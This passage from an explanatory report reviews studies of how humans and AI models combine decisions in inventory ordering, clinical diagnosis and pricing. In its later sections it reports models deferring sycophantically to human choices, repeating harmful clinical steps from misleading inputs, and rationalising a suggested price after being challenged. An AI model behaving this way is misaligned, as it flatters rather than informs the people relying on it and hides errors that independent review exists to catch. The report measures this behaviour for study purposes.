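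In human-anchored revision, the AI combines the human's decision with its own forecast, so the AI may count the same evidence twice. A statistical model trained on past human decisions and their outcomes could estimate the overlap from those records, much as the averaging formula allows for correlated errors. A language model given the buyer's order but no such records can't make that estimate. If her order and its forecast both rely on last week's sales, it may treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

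### Revising the orders of a formula

Combinations did better in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,320 simulated ordering problems, 600 of them based on real sales at the clothing retailer H&M. A standard formula estimates demand from past sales and calculates each order. The table gives average scores when the AI is Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no leftover stock, which is practically impossible.

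| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 |
| AI alone | 0.494 |
| AI makes the forecast, formula calculates the order | 0.501 |
| AI sees the formula's order and can change it | 0.538 |

The last arrangement closely resembles human-anchored revision. The AI started from a formula instead of a person's decision, but experts had designed the formula as a baseline policy, and the AI had to decide whether to depart from it. The AI had no revision limit, and it was given a description of the formula's assumptions, which indicated when a change was likely to be useful.

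The gains came from situations that the formula can't handle. In one set of problems, a quarter of the orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way. The AI's revisions raised the score on these problems from 0.154, for the formula alone, to 0.385. In another set, where demand rose steadily, the revisions raised it from 0.626 to 0.761. When demand varied randomly around a stable level, however, the revisions lowered the score from 0.802 to 0.771, because the AI mistook random variation for trends.

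The formula also partly corrected a weakness in the AI's objective. When running out of stock cost the same as having stock left over, the AI alone had leftover stock in 74% of periods. This rose only to 76% when running out cost 19 times as much. When the AI started from the formula's order, it responded somewhat more to costs, and the share rose from 67% to 74%. The formula alone was more responsive still.

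Baek and colleagues then ran a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played up to three of the problems based on real sales, each under a different arrangement.

| Who set the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| AI, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 |
| AI, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
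| Person, after seeing the formula's order and the AI's order with its reasons | 0.534 |

The last arrangement did about 10% better than the person without the AI or the AI alone, whichever was better, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain is also impressive because the people without the AI still had the formula, which made them a stronger baseline than unaided people.

People contributed most when the AI missed something. In one game, it often failed to detect missing orders, and participants ordered more than it had proposed. Giving the AI occasional guidance was much less useful than approving every order, and did no better than letting it decide alone.

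A higher average doesn't necessarily mean that anyone benefited from working with the AI as a partner. If weaker players copied the AI and stronger ones ignored it, the average could beat both the AI and the average unaided player, even though no player did better than both the AI and their own unaided play.

Ruling this out is difficult because nobody played the same game both with and without the AI. Baek and colleagues prove that the share of people who do better with the AI than both they and the AI would do alone is at least

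$$\max_t\,\big[F_a(t)-F_b(t)\big]$$

where $F_a(t)$ is the share of people for whom the better of the two solo scores is $t$ or lower, and $F_b(t)$ is the share who score $t$ or lower when working with the AI. For example, if 60% of people could reach at most 0.5 without the partnership, but only 20% of those in the partnership score 0.5 or lower, at least 40% must have gained.

The estimated minimum was 60.5% in one game, 30.2% in another and 35.9% in the third, with wide margins of error. These figures don't measure how many people did worse. In the game with the 30.2% minimum, the average change was slightly negative, so some participants probably did worse because they worked with the AI.

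Baek and colleagues also count any overall loss as zero, so their scores hide large losses. They do this to stop a few extreme results from dominating the average, but those results are the ones that matter for downside risk. Suppose an arrangement scores 0.6 in nine games out of ten and −5 in the tenth. Its true average is 0.04, but counting the loss as zero raises the average to 0.54, which ranks it above an arrangement that scores 0.5 every time.

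### Letting AI narrow the options

In the meta-analysis, human-AI combinations had the largest performance losses when the AI was better than the people. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) enabled people and AI together to outperform either alone in that situation by preventing people from completely rejecting the AI's judgment (*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*).

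The experiment used a game about fighting a wildfire on a map of 100 squares. Each turn, the player puts out the fire in one burning square, and the fire may spread from the others. An AI rates every burning square, and the player can choose only squares whose rating is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. The player can choose any burning square when $\varepsilon$ is 1, but usually only the best-rated one when $\varepsilon$ is near zero.

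In this design, the two ends of the range of $\varepsilon$ correspond to the person alone and, almost exactly, the AI alone. The best value of $\varepsilon$ therefore can't do worse on average than either of them, but someone has to find that value.

In the experiment, 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. At the best setting, they did about 30% better than people who could choose freely and 2.3% better than the AI. The 2.3% advantage may be partly luck, since Straitouri and colleagues tried about 40 settings and reported the best one.

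Finding a good setting could take many trials. Straitouri and colleagues prove that average results change gradually with $\varepsilon$, so a search can skip settings close to bad ones. But with the values they used, the theorem's limit on this change is more than a million points per unit of $\varepsilon$, in a game where results can differ by at most about 100 points. Their search therefore used a much lower limit of 150, and in one illustration it could use up to 30,000 games. A company could simulate that many games, but a hospital couldn't try out settings on 30,000 patients.

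They also plot the full distribution of results and report that players with the narrowed options did better throughout it. If so, their expected shortfall was also better for any share of worst cases. The evidence is weaker for the extremes than for the average. The distribution for the best settings covers roughly 2,000 games, so the worst 1% is only about 20 games, and the paper's statistical test compares averages.

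In this system the AI narrows the person's options, whereas under a revision limit the person's decision constrains the AI. Narrowing the options protects against the person's worst choices, but if the AI rules out every safe option, the person can't bring one back. To guard against the AI's errors, the person could instead rule out unacceptable options first and let the AI choose among the rest. This would still use the person's knowledge of what is dangerous, but the experiment didn't test it.

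### Judging separately

A person and an AI can't influence each other if they judge a case separately. *Beyond AI advice* evaluates a procedure in which they do this and a second person settles any disagreement without seeing the AI's answer. It used more than 41,000 existing judgments by 1,229 people, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and the likelihood of rearrest. For each case, the evaluation combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI.

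In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. It was also more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that came with an explanation. It was less accurate in three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right about 87% of those reviews and people about 51%, so the second person did little better than chance.

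If all errors are independent and both people are equally accurate, the procedure beats a single person whenever the AI is right more than half the time. It beats the AI if

$$\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If people are right 75% of the time and errors are independent, having a second person settle disagreements between the first person and the AI would beat any AI that is right less than 90% of the time. In practice, errors aren't independent, so the results are less favourable. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, but rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right.

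The AI alone was right in 77% of cases. The AI and the first person were both right in about 56%, only the AI was right in another 21%, and only the first person was right in 13%. Applying the second person's rates to the last two groups gives the procedure a rough accuracy of 56 + 15 + 6, or about 77%. The procedure was therefore about as accurate as the AI alone on average, although it was more accurate in some datasets and less accurate in others. By the same calculation, people with the AI's advice were right in about 74% of cases.

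The procedure was about 17 points less accurate than people without AI when the AI was wrong, and about 16 points more accurate when the AI was right. Average accuracy still improved because the AI was usually right. But if mistakes in the cases the AI gets wrong do more than about three times as much harm as other mistakes, people would do better without the procedure. This could easily happen with an AI that misses the rarest and most dangerous cancers.

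The second person also costs money, and the procedure needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Giving this role to the most accurate people makes good use of their time. With one of them as the second person, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points when the first person was among the least accurate, and by 5.6 points when the first person was also among the most accurate. With a second person from the least accurate group, it did slightly worse than AI advice.

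All these results come from recombining judgments people had already made. In a real clinic, the second doctor would know that each case had caused a disagreement, and might examine it more carefully or feel pressure to support a colleague.

### Who went first, and what happened in the worst cases

Few of these studies test human-anchored revision itself.

| Study | Who went first | Who had the last word | Compared with the better party | Evidence on the worst cases |
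|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Varied | The person, in over 95% of systems | Worse on average | None |
| Baek and colleagues, simulations | A formula | The AI | Better | Hidden, because losses count as zero |
| Baek and colleagues, classroom | A formula, then the AI | The person | Better | Hidden, because losses count as zero |
| Straitouri and colleagues | The AI | The person, within the AI's limits | Slightly better | Full distribution of results |
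| *Beyond AI advice* | Person and AI separately | A fixed rule, with a second person for disagreements | About equal | Accuracy when the AI is wrong, but not the cost of errors |

In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Cao, Jiang and colleagues added stock analysts' forecasts to the information that a machine-learning model used to predict stock returns. The model made the final prediction, with no limit on how far it could depart from the analysts' forecasts. Adding the forecasts made the model more accurate and substantially reduced its extreme errors. This is encouraging for the argument about downside risk. But an extreme forecasting error doesn't always lead to an extreme loss, because an investor who puts little money into each stock could survive many such errors.

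A tight limit on the size of revisions could also restrict the useful ones. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis of four companies whose staff adjusted an algorithm's demand forecasts. Small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. People may have made large changes only when they had a good reason, such as a planned promotion, and small ones out of habit. If an AI's revisions follow the same pattern, a limit of one fifth would allow all the useless changes and cut back the useful ones. Setting a minimum size for revisions as well as a maximum would stop the AI from making small changes without a good reason.

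## What happens when an AI reviews decisions people have already made?

A direct test of human-anchored revision would score three decisions in every case: an expert's alone, an AI model's alone, and the same model's revision of the expert's decision. No known test does this with expert decisions, but some researchers have come close, and a network of clinics in Kenya has used an AI to check thousands of clinicians' decisions as they are recorded.

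### Tests that come close

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), asked 70 US doctors to diagnose written cases with help from a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. In one group, 43 doctors first answered each case without AI. The AI then analysed the case, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticised each diagnosis. After that, the doctor could change the answer.

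These doctors scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%, although its lead over the assisted doctors could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis shows the same pattern for tasks where the AI is stronger than the person. But the doctors always made the final decision, so the trial doesn't show how good their answers would have been if the AI had revised them.

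The trial provides some evidence about bad outcomes. The doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most in practice, rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the falls were by one point and one was by two, while 13 of the rises were by three or four. In total, the doctors gained 102 points and lost 13. There were also fewer very low scores than before.

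This is encouraging for the claim about downside risk, but a lost point doesn't measure harm, since it could be a missed emergency or an unnecessary blood test. The doctors were compared with their own first answers, so some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the case twice. A group that took a second look without the AI would have shown how much.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested what an AI does with a clinician's answer. They used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then saw the case with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis anyway. An expert version of the list always contained the right diagnosis, and a misleading version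 never did.

Seeing the expert list raised the share of runs in which the model included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The misleading list lowered it by 5.4 points. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, showed no clear change.

If these averages carried over to ordinary clinicians, seeing a clinician's list would improve the model's own list as long as the clinician's contained the right diagnosis in more than about 21% of cases (5.4 / 25.8). If the model alone listed the right diagnosis in 75% of cases, it would list it in 95.4% of the cases where the clinician had it and 69.6% of the cases where the clinician didn't. With a clinician who had it in 80% of cases, the revised list would contain it in about 90%, more than either alone. The revised list would be better than the clinician's own unless the clinician had the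 right diagnosis in more than about 94% of cases.

The real benefit is probably smaller. Cases that mislead clinicians are likely to be harder for the model too, and nobody measured how often real clinicians had the right diagnosis in these 61 cases. Lopez and colleagues also point out that part of the gain came from the model repeating the expert's list.

The misleading lists came with next steps that an inexperienced clinician might recommend, and independent experts rated how much harm each step could do. The table gives the percentage of these steps that the models repeated.

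| Potential harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | Average of all 21 | Average with majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8 | 59.3 | 39.0 | 58.4 | 21.8 |
| Moderate | 87.9 | 48.5 | 34.3 | 54.6 | 23.0 |
| Severe | 90.2 | 37.7 | 31.1 | 41.0 | 9.7 |
| Death | 77.8 | 25.9 | 11.1 | 32.1 | 5.3 |

The misleading plan contained all of these harmful steps, so a clinician who followed the AI's revision instead would have taken fewer of them. But for some models, revision was more dangerous than having the AI decide alone. The share of harmful steps in GPT-4o's plans rose by 34 percentage points after it saw the clinician's plan, while Gemini 3 Pro's share rose by at most about half a point. These figures don't count new harmful steps that the models added.

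The majority rule keeps a step only if the model recommends it in more than half of 20 runs. It helped because the model repeated many of the harmful steps in only some runs. In the Beer Game, where the model made the same mistakes every time, taking the most common answer did not help. However, the last column probably exaggerates the benefit, because the other columns appear to count a step if the model repeated it in any of the 20 runs, whereas a clinic would normally run the model once. The percentages for potentially fatal steps also seem to be based on only 27 steps.

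One study, *Humans, Machine Learning, and Language Models in Union* (2025), measured the accuracy of people alone, a language model alone, and the model after it saw people's answers, but not for expert decisions. The task was to judge whether pairs of data tables could be combined. The model was shown how people had voted, for example that nine out of 13 had said yes, and how long they had taken. This information generally improved its accuracy, and in two versions of the task the model with the votes did at least as well as the majority of people.

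A majority is a much better starting point than one person's decision. In one version, individuals were right 70.3% of the time but the majority was right every time. Pooling seems to help in medicine too. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a HealthManagement.org article about a study with junior doctors, reports that combined lists of human diagnoses were particularly effective at boosting the models. An organisation could improve the starting point by asking several people, although this would multiply the cost.

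### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's AI Consult system, which reviews what clinicians write in the patient's electronic record.

AI Consult runs whenever the clinician finishes a main part of the record, such as the notes, diagnosis or prescription, and moves on. GPT-4o receives the record up to that point, along with a summary of local guidelines. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose whether to read. Red means a serious safety concern, and the clinician has to acknowledge the warning before continuing. Even after a red warning,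 the clinician makes the final decision, which AI Consult can influence but can't change.

Penda first tried running the check only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Human-anchored revision therefore seems to work best after a person has made a decision but before they have told anyone about it.

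Penda also relaxed the rule for red warnings. In early tests, a red warning appeared whenever the patient's history lacked details. These warnings weren't unreasonable, but they were very frequent, and clinicians who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

### What the reviews changed

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors examined 1,469 records from consultations in which clinicians used that version between July and September 2024.

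The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 (37%) of the clinicians' initial records, and in 137 of these the potential harm was severe or life-threatening. If these clinics are typical, the assumption that people make safe but suboptimal decisions is wrong for an important part of medicine, and a tight limit on AI revisions would leave many dangerous decisions in place.

The AI's advice reduced or removed a risk in 118 records (8.0%), but this was only about a fifth of the records that were risky initially. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 records, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of those (58%), introducing a possible harm into 4.6% of all records.

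The balance is positive if all these risks are equally serious, but the counts don't measure how serious each one is. The reviewers classed 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations as major concerns, but the clinicians may have been more or less likely to follow those than the minor ones. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025 and gave it to about half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians read the notes with the patients' identities removed and recorded any errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

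The paper also reports that preventing one error took 18.1 visits for diagnosis and 13.9 for treatment. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%. Most of the errors remained even though an AI had checked every important step.

A reviewer who judges errors from notes can't always tell whether the clinician never asked a question or asked it and didn't write down the answer. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the record, so it could reduce the number of apparent errors without changing the patient's care. Errors in taking the patient's history would be especially easy to reduce this way, and they fell the most, by 32%. Incomplete notes are less of a problem for judging treatment errors, such as an inappropriate drug, because the prescription is in the record.

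Patients' own reports were less conclusive. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also work for Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, so they weren't independent.

One result suggests that AI review can improve the decisions people make before the AI sees them. Among clinicians who had the system, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. These clinicians seem to have learned what triggers a warning and avoided it. The drop may partly reflect better care and partly better record-keeping.

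### A randomised trial with patients

The strongest evidence on patient outcomes comes from a trial in the same clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients.

Physicians who reviewed the written records of a sample of 2,000 visits judged the clinicians' decisions to be better with AI. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

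The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or more advanced care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants called the patients, and physicians then judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

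After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a slight harm. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Kawangware clinic, for example, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group.

This doesn't contradict the earlier finding of fewer errors. Suppose every treatment failure results from a treatment error, and 13% fewer errors would mean 13% fewer failures. The failure rate would then fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%. Detecting the smaller change would take roughly 130,000 patients, with the same allowance for the grouping of patients by clinician.

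The control group may also have benefited from AI, because clinicians at these clinics used the earlier version in nearly half of all consultations in 2024, and some in the group may have kept habits they learned from it. That would make the effect of AI look smaller than it is.

The trial had almost no chance of detecting a change in rare severe harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI might have prevented more than two-thirds of these events or nearly doubled them, adding about three for every 1,000 patients.

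The trial gives even less information about rarer events. If the AI caused a fatal mistake in one of every 5,000 consultations, there would be a 39% chance of seeing none among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom a bad decision could be especially dangerous.

Agweyu and colleagues describe the AI's assistance as safe in their summary, but warn in their discussion that finding no difference in severe events isn't evidence that the two arrangements are equally safe. Reviewers concluded that the AI caused none of the serious events in the trial. Their finding is useful evidence against frequent severe harm, but it can't rule out rare disasters.

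### Who should have had the last word?

Clinicians in the trial could reject the AI's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and rated 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

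Letting the clinician make the final decision therefore wasted much of the AI's good advice. But the experts rated 42 of the 1,000 recommendations as at least somewhat unsafe, and an AI that made the final decision would have carried out all of them. The trial didn't test a rule that sends rejected red warnings to a second clinician, which might keep more of the good advice without accepting all the bad advice.

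There was also no group in which the AI decided alone, so the trial can't test complementarity. A partial comparison would be easy to add, though someone would still have to examine the patients. AI Consult already runs when the clinician finishes the notes and before they enter a diagnosis, so it could record its own diagnosis and treatment plan then without showing them to anyone. Experts could later score the AI's plan, the clinician's first plan and the final plan without knowing which was which. To complete the test, they could also score a fourth plan, in which the AI rewrites the clinician's first one.

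### Does it matter who goes first?

With AI Consult, the clinician always works first and the AI reviews afterward. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this order matters. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

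People who answered before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it less often. When the AI marked a finding as present, they did too 65% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw the AI's answers from the start. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Contrary to expectations, answering first didn't take noticeably longer.

| | Correct | Findings missed | False alarms | Critical findings missed |
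|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 94% | 18% | 6% | 9% |
| Radiologists who saw the AI's answers at the start | 91% | 16% | 8% | 14% |
| Radiologists who answered first | 90% | 17% | 9% | 15% |

The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure because only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who marked everything as absent would be right about 93% of the time. The AI's clearest advantage is that it missed fewer critical findings, which need immediate care.

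Radiologists who had already answered almost never changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, including only about 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. Their final accuracy was 90%, so their accuracy without the AI must have been within one percentage point of that. An AI that could only offer advice made almost no difference for this group, even though it was more accurate than they were.

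The lower agreement helped when the AI was wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who answered first were right in 66% of the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its answers from the start. When the AI was right, they were right slightly less often, 94% compared with 96%. With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance.

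If these effects are real, they show the drawback of answering before seeing the AI's advice. When an AI is right 94% of the time, people have many more chances to miss good advice than to resist bad advice. Answering first would then be worthwhile only if mistakes in the cases the AI gets wrong did about eight times as much harm as other mistakes. For critical findings, however, the order made little difference to how often radiologists agreed with the AI. They may have examined those findings more carefully whatever the AI indicated.

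The doctors in the US trial were much more willing to reconsider than the radiologists. Fourteen of the 43 who answered first didn't discuss the cases with the AI beyond entering the required information, yet all 14 changed at least one answer after reading its analysis. This may be because their AI explained its criticisms, while the radiologists saw only a yes or no and a confidence score. However, the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

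In that trial, another 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. They scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who answered first. Everett and colleagues had enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points, so they can't say whether either order is better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be chance. They also took less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688, but that difference could be chance.

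Bad AI advice can mislead people whether they see it before or after making their own decision. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses, then reviewed an AI's suggestions, and occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with an incorrect suggestion. The paper reports separately how often doctors kept correct diagnoses and how often they kept incorrect ones. Separate rates are more useful than a single accuracy figure because an arrangement that prevents people from giving up good decisions may also prevent them from giving up bad ones.

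People with weaker starting decisions may gain the most from a review. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease and then saw diagnoses suggested by language models. Blood specialists did significantly better than other doctors before seeing the suggestions, but there was no significant difference between the groups afterwards. With seven doctors at each level of experience, the study could have missed real differences, though large ones had evidently shrunk.

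The order can also affect the AI's analysis. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when the doctor did. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. When the doctor went first, the AI had the doctor's answer as it wrote its analysis, so doctors who took its agreement as a second opinion may often have been reading a repeat of their own.

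## Does a model correct the human choice or defer to it?

When a model repeats a doctor's diagnosis, it may have reached the same diagnosis from the evidence, or it may have deferred to the doctor. The record looks the same either way, but a model that defers can't catch the doctor's mistakes.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) defines a model's sycophancy rate as how often it reports the user's view regardless of its own judgment. The table shows the effect of this rate on yes-or-no cases if people judge 75% of cases correctly, the AI's own judgment is right in 80%, and their errors are independent.

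| Sycophancy rate | Human mistakes the AI objects to | Accuracy when the AI agrees with the person | Accuracy if the AI has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 82% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 75% | 75% |

At a rate of 50%, average accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, but the AI misses three times as many human mistakes. Someone who assumes the AI judges independently will also trust its agreement too much.

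Deferring to a safe human choice only misses a chance to improve it. If the choice is dangerous, deference worsens the usual weakness of starting from a human decision, because people may take less care when they expect the AI to catch their errors.

### How much weight does a human choice deserve?

A model should usually move some way towards the human choice, because that choice carries information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving further towards a user's belief than the belief's value as evidence justifies.

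Suppose the grocery's system is typically off by 10 trays when it forecasts alone, the buyer's order is typically off by 20, and the errors are independent. The best weight on her order is

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_H^2}=\frac{100}{100+400}=0.2$$

and the combined error is 8.9 trays. If the system gives her order a weight of 0.8 instead, the error is 16.1 trays, and the shop would do better to hide her order from the system. But if the buyer were the more accurate of the two by the same margin, 0.8 would be the right weight. The size of the movement therefore doesn't show whether a model is deferring unless the tester also knows how reliable the person is.

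*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) works out a justified weight for financial advice, where a model sees a person's stated attitude to risk along with other facts about them. People don't answer such questions consistently, and the other facts already predict part of the answer. If $\rho$ is the reliability of the answer and $R^2$ is the share of its variation that the facts explain, the weight on the answer should be

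$$w=\frac{\rho-R^2}{1-R^2}$$

With a reliability of 0.47 and an $R^2$ of 0.21, the weight is 0.33. If someone's answer rises by one level on the scale, the model's estimate of their attitude should rise by only a third of a level.

### A simple test

A tester can measure how much weight a model gives the human choice by keeping the facts fixed and varying the stated choice at random. For the grocery, the tester could take 200 past evenings, leave the sales and weather records unchanged, and randomly set the stated order to 30 or 50 trays. If the model's forecasts average 36 trays when the order is 30 and 52 when it is 50, the weight is (52 − 36) / (50 − 30), or 0.8. The tester can work out what the weight should have been from past records of orders, forecasts and sales. If it should have been 0.2, the model is deferring to the human order.

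The orders have to be plausible, because a good system should ignore an order of 595 trays. Each case also needs several runs, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

Another common measure divides how far the answer moves towards the advice by the original gap between them. It becomes erratic when the gap is small. If the gap is one tray and the answer moves by three, the apparent weight is 300%. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore fits one weight to all its cases together. As a check, it calculates separate ratios after dropping gaps below five units and cutting off ratios outside the range 0 to 1.

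For yes-or-no questions, *BASIL* (2025) compares the change in a model's stated probability with the change that Bayes' rule implies. Suppose a model gives a scan a 30% chance of being abnormal, then learns that a radiologist who is right 80% of the time called it abnormal. The probability should rise to 63%. If the model raises it to 90%, the increase is 1.8 times as large as it should be.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used a similar ratio in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They found that the model overreacted mainly to disagreement. Advice that contradicted its answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, compared with 1.1 times for advice that agreed.

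Decisions written as text are harder to score, because someone has to judge whether the model repeated the person's idea. Lopez and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.1, to detect this repetition in their medical cases. A clinician checked GPT-5.1's ratings and found them highly accurate.

### The price of a T-shirt

Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested this in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, both among their makers' smaller models. Each model acted as a pricing expert for a new premium T-shirt. The instructions gave the unit cost ($12), a target margin and competitors' prices for similar shirts ($40 to $95). Without a suggested price, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97.

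In other runs, the researchers added one sentence saying that someone had suggested that a certain price was right. They tried eight prices and seven sources, including an intern, the user's manager and the consulting firm McKinsey, and ran each combination 300 times. In a separate design, the model first recommended a price, and the researchers then asked whether it was sure and gave it the same sentence.

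The table averages the results over all seven sources. The share of the gap is the change in the average recommendation divided by the distance to the suggested price. Where the two models received different prices, Claude's comes first.

| Suggested price | Claude: share of gap, suggestion given first | Claude: adopted exactly after one challenge | GPT: share of gap, suggestion given first | GPT: adopted exactly after one challenge |
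|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | 13% | 84% | 27% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | 46% | 100% | 45% | 26% |
| $78 / $70 | 45% | 98% | 88% | 32% |
| $100 / $90 | 15% | 64% | 54% | 1% |
| $160 | 5% | 13% | 12% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

When the suggestion came first, both models gave less weight to implausible prices, as a good adviser would. The T-shirt has no correct price, so the experiment can't show exactly how much weight was justified. Comparing the sources of the suggestion provides a partial check, because a hired consulting firm's suggestion should usually count for more than an intern's. When the suggestion was $78, Claude raised its price by $5.17 for the intern and $8.46 for McKinsey. When the suggestion was $70, GPT raised its price by about $11 for either source, which is hard to explain as a careful weighing of evidence.

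When the suggested price was $58, almost the same as GPT's usual recommendation, GPT's average recommendation rose past it to $60.52, which doesn't look like deference. The usual ratio would give a weight of about 340% here.

Claude deferred much more when it was challenged after answering. It recommended exactly $78 in 15% of runs when that price was suggested before it answered, but in 98% after a single challenge. It also changed its reasons to fit the new price. In one exchange, it first recommended $48. After being told that an intern preferred $160, it argued confidently for selling the T-shirt as a luxury product. Claude adopted the $160 price in 83% of conversations after up to five challenges.

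Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a challenge moves both models more than the same suggestion given at the start. This is true of how often the models adopted the suggestion exactly, but the results show the opposite for GPT's average price when the suggestion was very low. A suggestion of $26 lowered GPT's average by $8.30 when it came first but by only about 20 cents when GPT had already answered. Answering first seems to have protected GPT from very low suggestions while leaving Claude more exposed.

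The researchers varied only the timing and how much information the models received, and tested no remedy as such. When they left out the target margin and the cost of winning a customer, Claude adopted the $78 suggestion exactly in 27% of runs instead of 15%, though its average price moved by about the same amount. GPT changed little. They dropped a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, because its answers were unreliable. It had shown almost no sensitivity to the suggested prices, so the published results may make deference look more common among models than it is.

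### Does a sycophantic adviser make people's choices worse?

If a person makes the final decision, a sycophantic model does harm only by influencing that person. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 people, who were each given ten of 30 decision tasks. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, sharing money with a stranger and choosing how much to produce when demand is uncertain.

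People first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to have no chat, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or to talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Afterwards they made their final choice.

To check how sycophantic the chatbots were, the researchers sent each one opening messages that described the same task but stated opposite leanings. The ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the stated leaning. They also sent the messages to 54 other models, and every one gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average.

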